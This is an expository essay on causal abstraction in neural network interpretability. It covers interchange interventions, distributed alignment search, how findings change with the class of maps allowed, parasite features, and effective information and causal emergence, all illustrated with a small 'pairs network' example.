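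Differences that τ discards don't affect whether the equation holds. Two ways of setting B2 to 0 may produce different scores, as long as τ maps both scores to the same value of C. Exact abstraction therefore guarantees that B2's effect on C is realization-insensitive, but it doesn't guarantee this for B2's effect on every later neuron.

Researchers don't usually know in advance how to translate a trained network's hidden activations into values of high-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe how to construct this map by running the network on each input, recording the state of the chosen neurons, and labeling that state with the high-level variable's value on the same input. If two inputs produce the same state but need different labels, there is no map and the abstraction fails. The procedure therefore tests whether the high-level variable supervenes on the chosen neurons.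 B2 does not supervene on h3 alone, because h3 is 0 both when the second pair matches and when (h3,h4) is (0,1), and B2 has different values in these two cases.

### States that no input produces

A map built in this way covers only states that occur when the network runs on some input. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the same limit, and their example would fail without it. No input of 0s and 1s puts (h1,h2) in the state (1,1). If we force the pair into that state while the second pair matches, the circuit gives C = 1, because the map counts equal neurons as a match. But the network's score is 0.02, which gives C = 0.

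The two models also disagree if the second pair differs. The circuit then gives C = 0, but the network's score is 0, so it gives C = 1. In both cases the later layers treat (1,1) as a mismatch of size 2, because they respond to the sum of h1 and h2, not to whether they are equal.

This suggests a better rule: B1 is 1 only if h1 + h2 is 0. It agrees with the old rule on every state that an input of 0s and 1s produces, and it also gives the right result for (1,1). But it fails if we force (h1,h2) to (0.004,0) while (h3,h4) is (0,1). Both pairs then differ, so the circuit gives C = 1, but the network's score is about 0.002, so the network gives C = 0. No rule that sorts each pair's states into two classes can work for all positive activations, because the network's output depends on the ratio between the two differences.

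The circuit is therefore an abstraction of the network only within a range of states. This limit matters little if we want to explain what the network does on its actual inputs. But it affects how we interpret experiments, because setting activations to zero or adding a large vector to them can move a network outside that range. If B2 then seems to have the wrong effect, we have learned little about what it does in normal operation.

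Interchange interventions are safer but can also produce new states. In the pairs network, copying a whole pair of hidden neurons from another input always leaves the first hidden layer in one of nine states that ordinary inputs also produce. But copying h3 alone from an input with the pattern (1,0) into one with (0,1) gives (1,1), which no ordinary input produces. In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which neurons belong together, so they can easily make the same mistake.

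### Finding the equality algorithm after a rotation

There may also be no set of neurons that belongs to a single variable. Let s be the size of the difference in the first pair and t the size of the difference in the second. Suppose we rebuild the pairs network so that its hidden layer holds only two numbers, u = s + t and v = t − s. Later layers can recover s and t from these, so the network gives the same answers as before.

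We run the network on a base input, (1,1,0,1), and copy values from a source input, (0,1,1,1). On the base, s = 0 and t = 1, so u and v are both 1. On the source, s = 1 and t = 0, so u is 1 and v is −1. Copying v from the source changes s to 1 and t to 0, and the network still answers no. The circuit would answer yes if v were the location of B1, because both pairs would then differ, or of B2, because both would then match. Copying u also fails, because u is 1 on both inputs. The two matches are still present, but along axes at 45 degrees to the u and v axes. If we convert to s and t, copy t and convert back, the network correctly answers yes.

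*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that finds such axes automatically. The method runs the network on a base input and a source input and multiplies the layer's activations by a rotation matrix. It then replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates back and runs the later layers. The high-level algorithm determines what the output should be after this swap. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, adjusts the rotation to bring the actual output closer to that target, while the network's weights stay fixed.

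The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network with three layers of neurons that they had trained on the two-pairs task. Each object was a random vector, and the network's answers were all correct, even for vectors that were not in its training data. They tested three algorithms that all solve the task but compute different intermediate values. The table gives the best accuracy for each algorithm in the first layer. The search over unrotated neurons covered only runs of neighbouring neurons, which may be why the last column is sometimes higher.

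| What the algorithm computes first | With rotation | Search over unrotated neurons | Unrotated neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance would give an accuracy of about 0.50 here. The trained network therefore has two internal variables that behave like B1 and B2, although none of the groups of neurons the researchers tried behaved like them. By the third layer, the accuracy for both matches was at most 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined the two variables into an answer.

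These are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same data they had used to find the rotation. A flexible enough search might produce high scores even in a network that has learned nothing, so they also tried the method on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The risk of spurious scores grows as the map is allowed to be more flexible, and other researchers have proved that the test becomes trivial if any map is allowed.

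A layer can also get a perfect score without having computed the variable. If we treat the inputs x3 and x4 in the pairs network as the location of B2, copying both from another input always gives the answer the circuit predicts, although the network has not yet compared them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example in BERT, which they had trained on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". After a rotation, the accuracy for "the first word implies the second" was 1.00. A second rotation split the same coordinates into parts that carried the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so that layer seems to have stored the two words rather than the relation between them. When they tried the same split on the first match in the equality network, the accuracy was only 0.51, which is good evidence that this network had computed the match itself.

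### Birth years in a language model

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used distributed alignment search to check probes on Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and read the decade from its prediction of the next digit. They looked for a single direction in its activations that carries the birth year. To test a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another person's and measured how far the predicted decade then was from the second person's.

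They compared an ordinary probe, a regularized probe (one with a penalty on large weights) and distributed alignment search. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors. The first is scaled so that always guessing the average birth year scores 1, and the second is in squared decades.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None (no swap) | – | 13.7 |
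| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularized probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that was best for reading the birth year had no effect on the answer, and the one with the most effect was the worst for reading it. The explanation lies in how a probe sets its weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

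weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then gets a large weight if it has even a slight correlation with the birth year, and with 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 names some such correlations will arise by chance. Two people's activations barely differ along such a direction, so swapping them changes almost nothing. A much larger push might have had an effect, but it could also have put the model in a state that no input produces.

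Chance correlations do not fully explain the difference between the methods. Emneby and colleagues found the same difference in a small transformer for which they had every possible short input, so there was no sampling noise. The ordinary probe's error after an intervention was about a hundred times that of the other two methods.

In Llama-2-7B, swapping even the best direction moved the answer only part of the way. The root-mean-square error fell from 3.7 decades to 2.5. Some of the information may be stored in other directions. The model may also lack some people's birth years, in which case even a perfect swap would leave some error.

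Researchers can get closer agreement in small models where they know the ideal calculation. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers of about 4,000 parameters each on sequences in which one symbol, the cause, influences two others. After seeing one or two effects, an ideal predictor would hold a degree of belief about the cause. Different sequences can realize the same belief. For instance, two effects that point in opposite directions cancel out in either order. Mohammadpour and Franke found an internal variable that tracks this belief, and changing it altered the models' predictions in line with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. This held even for combinations of symbols left out of training.

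### What an imperfect score means

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the defining equation holds. The version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues requires a way to compare two high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarizes the results. For interchange intervention accuracy, the comparison is whether the outputs are the same, and the statistic is the average. Others have proposed using the worst case instead.

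The pairs network shows how much these choices matter. We pick the base and the source at random from the sixteen inputs, then copy the values at what we think is B2's location from the source to the base. The table shows how often the network then agrees with the circuit.

| What we copy | All swaps | Swaps that should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| h3 and h4 | 100% | 100% |
| x3 and x4 | 100% | 100% |
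| h3 only | 69% | 50% |
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |

The score is 69% even though the network follows the circuit exactly, because we have missed half of B2's location. Copying nothing would still score 50%, because the source and the base have the same value of B2 half the time. For this reason, when Geiger, Lu and colleagues mapped the locations in BERT, they counted only swaps that should change the answer.

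We also can't tell from an average why some swaps fail. We may have copied too few neurons, the variable's realizers may have different effects, or the network may use another algorithm. We can learn more from the individual failures. When we copy only h3, for example, every failed swap is between an input where h4 is 1 and one where it is 0, which indicates that h4 is the neuron we left out.

Whether a variable with an interchange intervention accuracy below 100% is a cause depends on the account of causation. On Woodward's weaker definition, one intervention that changes the output is enough, so a variable could be a cause even if its score is far below 100%. On the stricter definition, a single failure may rule it out. Stern and Eva suggested that some violations of such conditions may be worse than others, and interchange intervention accuracy is one way to measure how bad they are.

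We could also limit the claim to inputs where it holds exactly. For BERT, Geiger, Lu and colleagues took 1,000 examples, tried all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. On that set the algorithm is an exact abstraction. The claim about the pairs network is similarly restricted to inputs of 0 and 1, since its circuit fails for some real-valued inputs. But we can state that restriction before running any test, whereas Geiger, Lu and colleagues chose their set by looking at the results. Unless someone can say what the examples in it have in common, we can't use the set to predict when the algorithm will explain a new case.

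Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider redefining the variable. Suppose a network follows the circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. If we replaced B2 with a new variable, B2*, that makes the same exception, the new circuit would fit perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements that circuit and not the original. But B2* is correct by definition, so the network would never misrepresent anything. If we keep B2, we can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it mistook a mismatch for a match. That seems the better explanation when there are few exceptions. When there are many, it is harder to justify calling them mistakes.

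### Which sense of "epiphenomenal" the experiments rule out

A variable is not epiphenomenal (readable but unused) if copying the values at its location changes the output as the algorithm predicts much more often than copying those at an inert location would. This conclusion applies only to the inputs and the effect that the researchers tested. The evidence is strong for the equality network, because accuracy was perfect and the match could not be split into separate objects. It is weaker but still clear for birth years in Llama-2-7B, where swapping one direction nearly halved the squared error.

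Kim could accept an accuracy of 100% and still hold that only the activations are causes. But the experiments bear on Woodward's defence of high-level explanation, which requires differences between realizers to be conditionally irrelevant. Perfect accuracy over all swaps shows this for the realizers that occurred, because some swaps replace one realizer of a value with another and should not change the answer. The equality network meets that condition on the inputs tested. The birth-year results don't establish it for Llama-2-7B, because two people born in the same year may differ along the chosen direction, and Emneby and colleagues don't report errors separately for swaps between people born in the same year.

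## Why passing an intervention test may not be enough

In the equality network, a rotation of the activations was enough to find both matches. If researchers may use any abstraction map at all, they can find almost any variable in almost any network, including variables that the network doesn't use.

### An old objection to computational explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem for computers in general. If running a program only means that someone can pair a system's successive states with the program's, then almost everything runs almost every program. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, and a rock warms through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second B, the rock has run the program.

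The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also stand in the same causal relations as the program's parts. The rock has no part that we could change to send the program down a different path. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by requiring that each variable have its own location and that every swap give the right result. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that even these conditions are too weak if the map can take any form.

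### Any algorithm in any network

Their theorem concerns an algorithm for some task and a network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless. Sentences and digital images qualify.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
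- The network performs the task correctly.

Some map then gives the algorithm an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.

We can see how the proof works by looking for an absurd algorithm in the pairs network. The algorithm first computes L, which is 1 if x3 is larger than x4 and 0 otherwise. It then checks L against the inputs, and gives the right answer if L is correct and the wrong answer if it isn't. L is always correct on an ordinary run, so the algorithm gets all sixteen inputs right. But setting L to the wrong value always reverses the answer.

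On the input (1,1,0,1), L is 0 and the answer is no, so the algorithm predicts that copying L from the input (1,1,1,0), where L is 1, will change the answer to yes. But the network's answer stays no, because swapping one realizer of "differs" for the other never changes it.

To make the algorithm pass, we number the nine possible states of the first hidden layer and describe each one with new coordinates. The first coordinate is L, the second is the state's number and the other two are 0. If the state for (1,1,0,1) is number 2, its coordinates are (0,2,0,0). Copying L from the other input gives (1,2,0,0). No input produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose (0.5,0,0.5,0), which no input of 0s and 1s produces and for which the network outputs yes. There are nine such combinations and infinitely many unused states for either output, so we can assign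 each combination a state that gives the output the algorithm predicts, and the absurd algorithm then passes every swap.

The effect of L on the answer comes entirely from our table of substitutions. The general proof uses the same method layer by layer, but each new coordinate identifies the whole state, so any coordinate can stand for any variable. The proof requires that the inputs can be put in a list, so that unused states never run out.

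The pairs network violates the second assumption, because (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) produce the same hidden state. No map, however complicated, can recover "x3 is 1" from that layer. L was available only because h3 and h4 still encode the direction of a mismatch. So a layer that discards information can rule out some algorithms even if we allow any map.

### Experiments on networks that cannot do the task

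The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether training finds one, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used neural networks as maps. They chose reversible networks so that they could translate the swapped coordinates back into activations.

They first repeated the two-pairs experiment. Accuracy for the two matches again fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but it was close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear maps. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores the matches therefore depends on the kind of map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. Accuracy for one algorithm, which stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every map. Follow-up tests suggested that the information was present but the maps weren't powerful enough to use it.

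The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's internal variable records which of the two people is the giver. The two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the two smaller ones, with 31 million and 70 million, did not. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect in the untrained versions, and less accurate in the two smaller models after training.

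An untrained model can't work out who received the mango, but its activations still differ between sentences. A powerful map can use those differences to do the task itself. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test had not revealed the problem.

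The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Smaller non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. The complexity a map needs in order to succeed may therefore be better evidence than whether any map succeeds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally.

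### Counting the explanations of one small network

The problem has other sources besides powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and check each against the field's usual criteria.

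They tried two strategies. In the first, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each subnetwork, or circuit, that still gave all the right answers by itself. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons where interchange interventions always gave the predicted result. They tested two of the 56 candidate formulas. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", and requires both to be true. The other computes "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and requires either to be true.

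| What they counted | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that work perfectly alone | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Perfect mappings for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect mappings. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

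These numbers overstate the disagreement in one respect. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same information in two places. In the pairs network, both the sum h3 + h4 and the neuron g4 record whether the second pair differs. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed, though in the pairs network we can choose between them. The neuron h3 is 1 exactly when x3 is 1 and x4 is 0, and h4 is 1 exactly when x4 is 1 and x3 is 0, which is the second algorithm. The first algorithm requires a neuron or sum that records whether at least one input is 1. It can't be in that layer, because h3 and h4 are both 0 when x3 and x4 are both 0 and also when they are both 1.

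### Two inputs that always agree

An explanation can also pass because nobody has tried the inputs that would refute it. For example, a network might have two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1. One hidden neuron copies the first input, and the output copies that neuron. Another hidden neuron copies the second input but isn't connected to the output.

Now suppose an algorithm has one input, an internal variable that copies the input, and an output that copies the internal variable. We match the algorithm's input with the network's second input, and its internal variable with the neuron that copies the network's first input. On both permitted inputs, all the matched values agree. If we set the internal variable and its matching neuron to 1 when the inputs are 0, both outputs are 1. The algorithm passes every test on its internal variable, even though its input is matched with a network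 input that has no effect on the output.

If the inputs could differ, the input (1,0) would expose the mistake, because the network outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0. One could defend the algorithm by limiting it to cases where the inputs agree. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still be wrong about the cause, because changing the second input alone never changes the output.

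Restricting the pairs network to inputs of 0 and 1 excludes cases that a good explanation was never meant to cover, but the restriction in this example lets a bad explanation pass the test. A researcher who studies a language model using sentences in which two properties always occur together could accept a bad explanation for the same reason. Passing the test can't show which property the model uses until the researcher finds sentences that have one property but not the other.

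### Setting a variable by replacing functions

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case that more inputs would not settle. They consider a second circuit for the two-pairs task, with the same four inputs but different internal variables:

- D1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it differs.
- D2 is 1 if both pairs show the same relation and 0 otherwise, computed directly from all four inputs.
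- C copies D2.

D1 is idle, and nothing records whether the second pair matches. Yet we can translate this circuit exactly into the original one. B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal. For instance, if the first pair matches and the overall answer is yes, the second pair must match too.

We "set B2 to 1" in the new circuit by changing D2's function so that it checks only whether x1 and x2 match. On the input (1,1,0,1), D2 then changes from 0 to 1 and so does C, as the original circuit predicts. We set B1 to 1 by fixing D1 at 1 and making D2 check only whether x3 and x4 match. B1 therefore affects C, although D1, which always has the same value, does not. This is consistent because changing D1 alone counts as changing B1 and B2 together, which leaves C unchanged.

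It is debatable whether these operations are still interventions. In the ordinary sense, an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but D2 still depends on x1 and x2 after we set B2. Some definitions are broader. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) allows interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow any operation on a model's functions, as long as the operations combine as ordinary interventions do. For example, setting B1 and then B2 must have the same result as setting B2 and then B1.

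We can't simply ban function replacement, because that would also exclude the rotations that revealed the matches in the trained equality network. Rotations need function replacement too. For example, one version of the pairs network stores u = s + t and v = t − s, where s and t are the sizes of the two differences. To set s to 0 and leave t alone, we have to change both u and v to (u + v)/2, so their new values depend on their old ones.

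The two cases differ in how much of the computation the replacement does. In the rotated network, we only take an average, and the later layers still compare the pairs. In the new circuit, the function we insert makes the comparison that decides the answer, and C just copies the result, so we have supplied the step that the experiment was supposed to find. This seems a good reason to deny that the new circuit uses B2, although it doesn't set an exact limit on how much a replacement may compute.

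Without some limit on what counts as an intervention, a causal claim can become impossible to refute. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue in which Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to set B to 5, which should leave A unchanged. When A changes, Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, so she accepts the experiment only when the result fits her claim. They prove that, under a rule like Sofia's, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. They conclude that researchers have to decide on other grounds which actions count as which interventions. Distributed alignment search runs a similar risk, because it chooses a map based on whether it gives the predicted outputs. The result can still count against the algorithm if researchers limit the maps beforehand and test the chosen one on new swaps.

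### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to linear maps, such as rotations. One argument for it is that each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer, so the next layer can easily use a variable stored in linear form. Linear maps also rule out a table of substitutions like the one for L, because with four neurons, a linear map's effect on four independent patterns determines its effect on every other pattern.

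However, allowing only linear maps may exclude real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose its activation is 2 for a woman and −2 for a man, and another neuron controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". We run the model on "The man next to the counter", but replace its value along the direction halfway between the two neurons with the value from "The woman next to the counter". This raises both neurons by 2, so the verb changes from "is" to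 "are", as if the subject's gender controlled it. Running the model without a swap would expose this particular mistake, because it still writes "is" after the phrase about the woman.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real models to which no one had added a neuron. Their experiments covered grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

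One could also limit how much a map amplifies a signal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that never lengthen a vector in either direction. This limit makes it harder to build a variable from a faint signal, but it doesn't exclude the gender example, where the signal is strong and a rotation is enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalization. If a child who can compare faces really uses the original circuit, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task. This standard counts against the maps that failed on new names, and against the table for L, which covers only nine states. But whether a map passes depends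 on which new inputs researchers try, since the maps for Pythia passed until the names changed.

Simplicity is harder to apply. Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation. Researchers also don't agree on how to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

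Some philosophers would instead require the variable's states to represent something. On the view that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, a state in the middle of a network gets its content largely from its causal role. We would then need to know which algorithm the network implements to know what the state represents, so we couldn't use its content to identify the algorithm. Content could help only if it had another source, such as the state's role in how the network learns or generalizes.

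### Many causes, or the investigator's choice

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, and that our reluctance to say so in cases like the D1 and D2 circuit is about which explanations are good. This leads to pluralism, the view that a great many high-level variables are causes. Pluralism needs three premises: that a variable is a cause if intervening on it changes the effect, that function replacements count as interventions, and that a causal claim can be true without explaining much. Woodward's weaker definition supplies the first. The second is the easiest to reject, for the reason given above, and without it neither L nor the B2 of the new circuit has to count as a cause.

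Pluralism makes it easy to defend B2 against exclusion, but it also makes the defence less valuable. If L is also a cause of the answer under the absurd map, we learn little about the pairs network from the claim that B2 is a cause unless we know which map was used. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic attitude on which this would be acceptable, because several explanations can be satisfactory if each allows prediction and control. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

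Sceptics conclude that the choice of variable reflects the investigator rather than the network. Their argument needs three premises. The first is that incompatible variables pass the same tests, which the counts support. The second is that no fact about the network favours one of these variables, and the third is that a variable is a discovery only if such facts select it. The second premise is too strong. Baumgartner's two diagrams predicted the same result for every possible experiment, but rival maps often make different predictions for inputs or states that nobody has tried. The network's wiring and the information that a layer has lost can also favour one variable over another.

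Ayonrinde and Jaburi oppose scepticism. They hold that a network's own computations over its learned representations already form an explanation of its behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's, layer by layer. On this standard, the original circuit is not a faithful account of the circuit with D1 and D2, because the circuit with D1 and D2 never compares two verdicts. But we need a map to match an algorithm's steps with a trained network's layers, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

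Sceptics are right that researchers choose which variables to test and which maps to allow, partly based on what they want to explain. But those choices don't determine the result. Anyone who decides in advance to swap only whole neurons in the pairs network will find that B2 passes and that L, with its absurd algorithm, fails.

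## Effective information and the argument for causal emergence

An intervention test can show that B2 affects the answer, but not whether B2 or its neurons have the stronger effect. That comparison requires a measure of causal strength. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) use one called effective information (EI). They found that grouping a system's states can raise its EI, and they call the increase causal emergence.

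### From entropy to effective information

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. If one outcome has probability 3/4 and the other 1/4, the entropy is only 0.81 bits, because we can usually guess the outcome. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is 0.

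Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. For a cause C and an effect E, it is the entropy of the effect minus the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the cause:

I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C)

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between causes and effects when an experimenter sets the causes. For a system with n states, we put the system into each state with probability 1/n, let it run for one step and record the next state. Mutual information normally measures only correlation, so a barometer has mutual information with storms even though it doesn't cause them. But because we choose the starting state at random, as in a randomized drug trial, no hidden common cause can explain a connection between the starting state and the next one.

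Equal probabilities also keep EI from depending on how often each state normally occurs. Hoel (2017) points out in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* that how often people use a light switch doesn't affect its causal connection to the bulb. Using equal probabilities as the intervention distribution is controversial, and *Causal Emergence* (2022) traces several of the theory's problems partly to this choice.

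### Determinism, degeneracy and size

Hoel and colleagues show that EI depends on three properties of a system:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log2 n

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, write the two terms in brackets as follows:

- determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log2 n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log2 n

Determinism measures how reliably each state leads to a particular next state. It is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state.

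Degeneracy is the extent to which different causes lead to the same effects. It is 0 if every next state is equally likely when averaged over all the interventions, and 1 if all states lead to the same next state. A system with degeneracy 1 is perfectly deterministic, but its EI is 0 because the state we set it to has no effect on the next one.

Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only when each state has exactly one successor, which it shares with no other state.

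The factor log2 n measures the system's size. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial with 256 brightness settings. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits, because the dial gives us more to control. This factor therefore favours detailed descriptions, and a coarse one can have a higher EI only if it gains enough effectiveness to make up for having fewer states.

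### Two systems with the same effective information

Two example systems each have four states, a, b, c and d. In the scattering system, a, b and c each lead to a, b or c with probability 1/3. In the merging system, a, b and c always lead to a. In both systems, d always leads to d.

If we start the scattering system in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits. But starting in a, b or c leaves three equally likely successors, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. We start in one of those states three-quarters of the time, so H(E|C) is 1.19 bits and EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

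In the merging system, each state fully determines the next, so H(E|C) is 0. But the next state is a with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4, so H(E) is only 0.81 bits, and EI is again 0.81 bits.

Suppose we group a, b and c into a single state, G. In both systems G always leads to G and d always leads to d, so the grouped systems are identical.

| | Scattering system | Merging system | Either system after grouping |
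|---|---|---|---|
| Size (log2 n) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Effectiveness | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| EI in bits | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

Grouping halves the size but more than doubles the effectiveness. Causal emergence is the grouped system's EI minus the original system's, which is 0.19 bits here.

The increase is possible because grouping changes the intervention distribution. To set the system to G, Hoel and colleagues set it to a, b and c equally often and average the results. They also set it to G and d equally often. So a, b and c each have probability 1/6 and d has probability 1/2, whereas each of the four had probability 1/4 before grouping. If we kept the original probabilities, grouping could never increase the mutual information.

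The gain can be much larger in bigger systems. Hoel considers scattering systems in which all states but one lead at random to one another. EI is about half a bit with eight states and approaches 0 as the number of states grows, while the grouped system always has 1 bit.

### Emergence without noise

Many examples of causal emergence resemble the scattering system, in which grouping hides random behaviour. But a deterministic system can also show causal emergence if it sends several states to the same successor, as the merging system does. The fact that a neural network's forward pass is deterministic therefore doesn't rule out causal emergence.

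Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi give a larger example with six AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1. The gates form three pairs, and each pair controls the next one in a cycle. A pair in state 00, 01 or 10 sets the next pair to 00, and a pair in state 11 sets it to 11. Each link therefore works like a merging system and contributes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43 bits. If we describe each pair as "on" or "off", each link contributes 1 bit and the EI rises to 3 bits.

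The pairs network shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the first pair matches, and we measure EI between something we set in the second pair and the network's answer.

| What we set | Number of values | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern in h3 and h4 | 3 | 0.92 |
| B2 (whether the second pair matches) | 2 | 1 |
| L (whether h3 is larger than h4) | 2 | 0.31 |
| The inputs x3 and x4 | 4 | 1 |

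Two of the three patterns in h3 and h4 give the answer no, and one gives yes. Setting the neurons to each pattern equally often therefore produces "no" two-thirds of the time, so the answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Setting B2 to each value equally often produces each answer half the time, which raises the entropy to 1 bit, so B2 has a slightly higher EI than the neurons that realize it. L has a much lower EI, because setting it to 0 sometimes gives yes and sometimes no. EI therefore ranks B2 above L, as Woodward's stricter definition of causation does.

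However, merging states is not sufficient for emergence. The four combinations of x3 and x4 also lead to only two answers, but two combinations lead to each, so the answers are already equally likely and grouping the combinations does not raise EI. In a deterministic system, grouping can raise EI only if some effects have more causes than others. B2 shows causal emergence relative to the hidden layer only because "differs" has two realizers there and "matches" has one.

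The result also depends on which states we count as possible. If we include the forced state (1,1), which leads to "no", then three states lead to "no" and one leads to "yes", as in the merging system. The neurons' EI then falls to 0.81 bits.

Real-valued activations make this harder, because we also have to decide how finely to distinguish them. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, note that in a deterministic system with continuous variables, infinite precision would give infinite information. They therefore include errors in both setting and measuring the variables. In their example of a dimmer switch, the full range of positions has an EI of more than 1 bit when the errors are small. When the errors are large, using only the two end positions gives a higher EI, because the effects of the positions between them are hard to tell apart.

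### One-to-one systems

A system that sends each state to a different successor can't show causal emergence. Its effectiveness is already 1, so grouping states can't raise it and only reduces the system's size. With four states, such a system has an EI of 2 bits, while any grouping leaves at most three states and so at most 1.58 bits.

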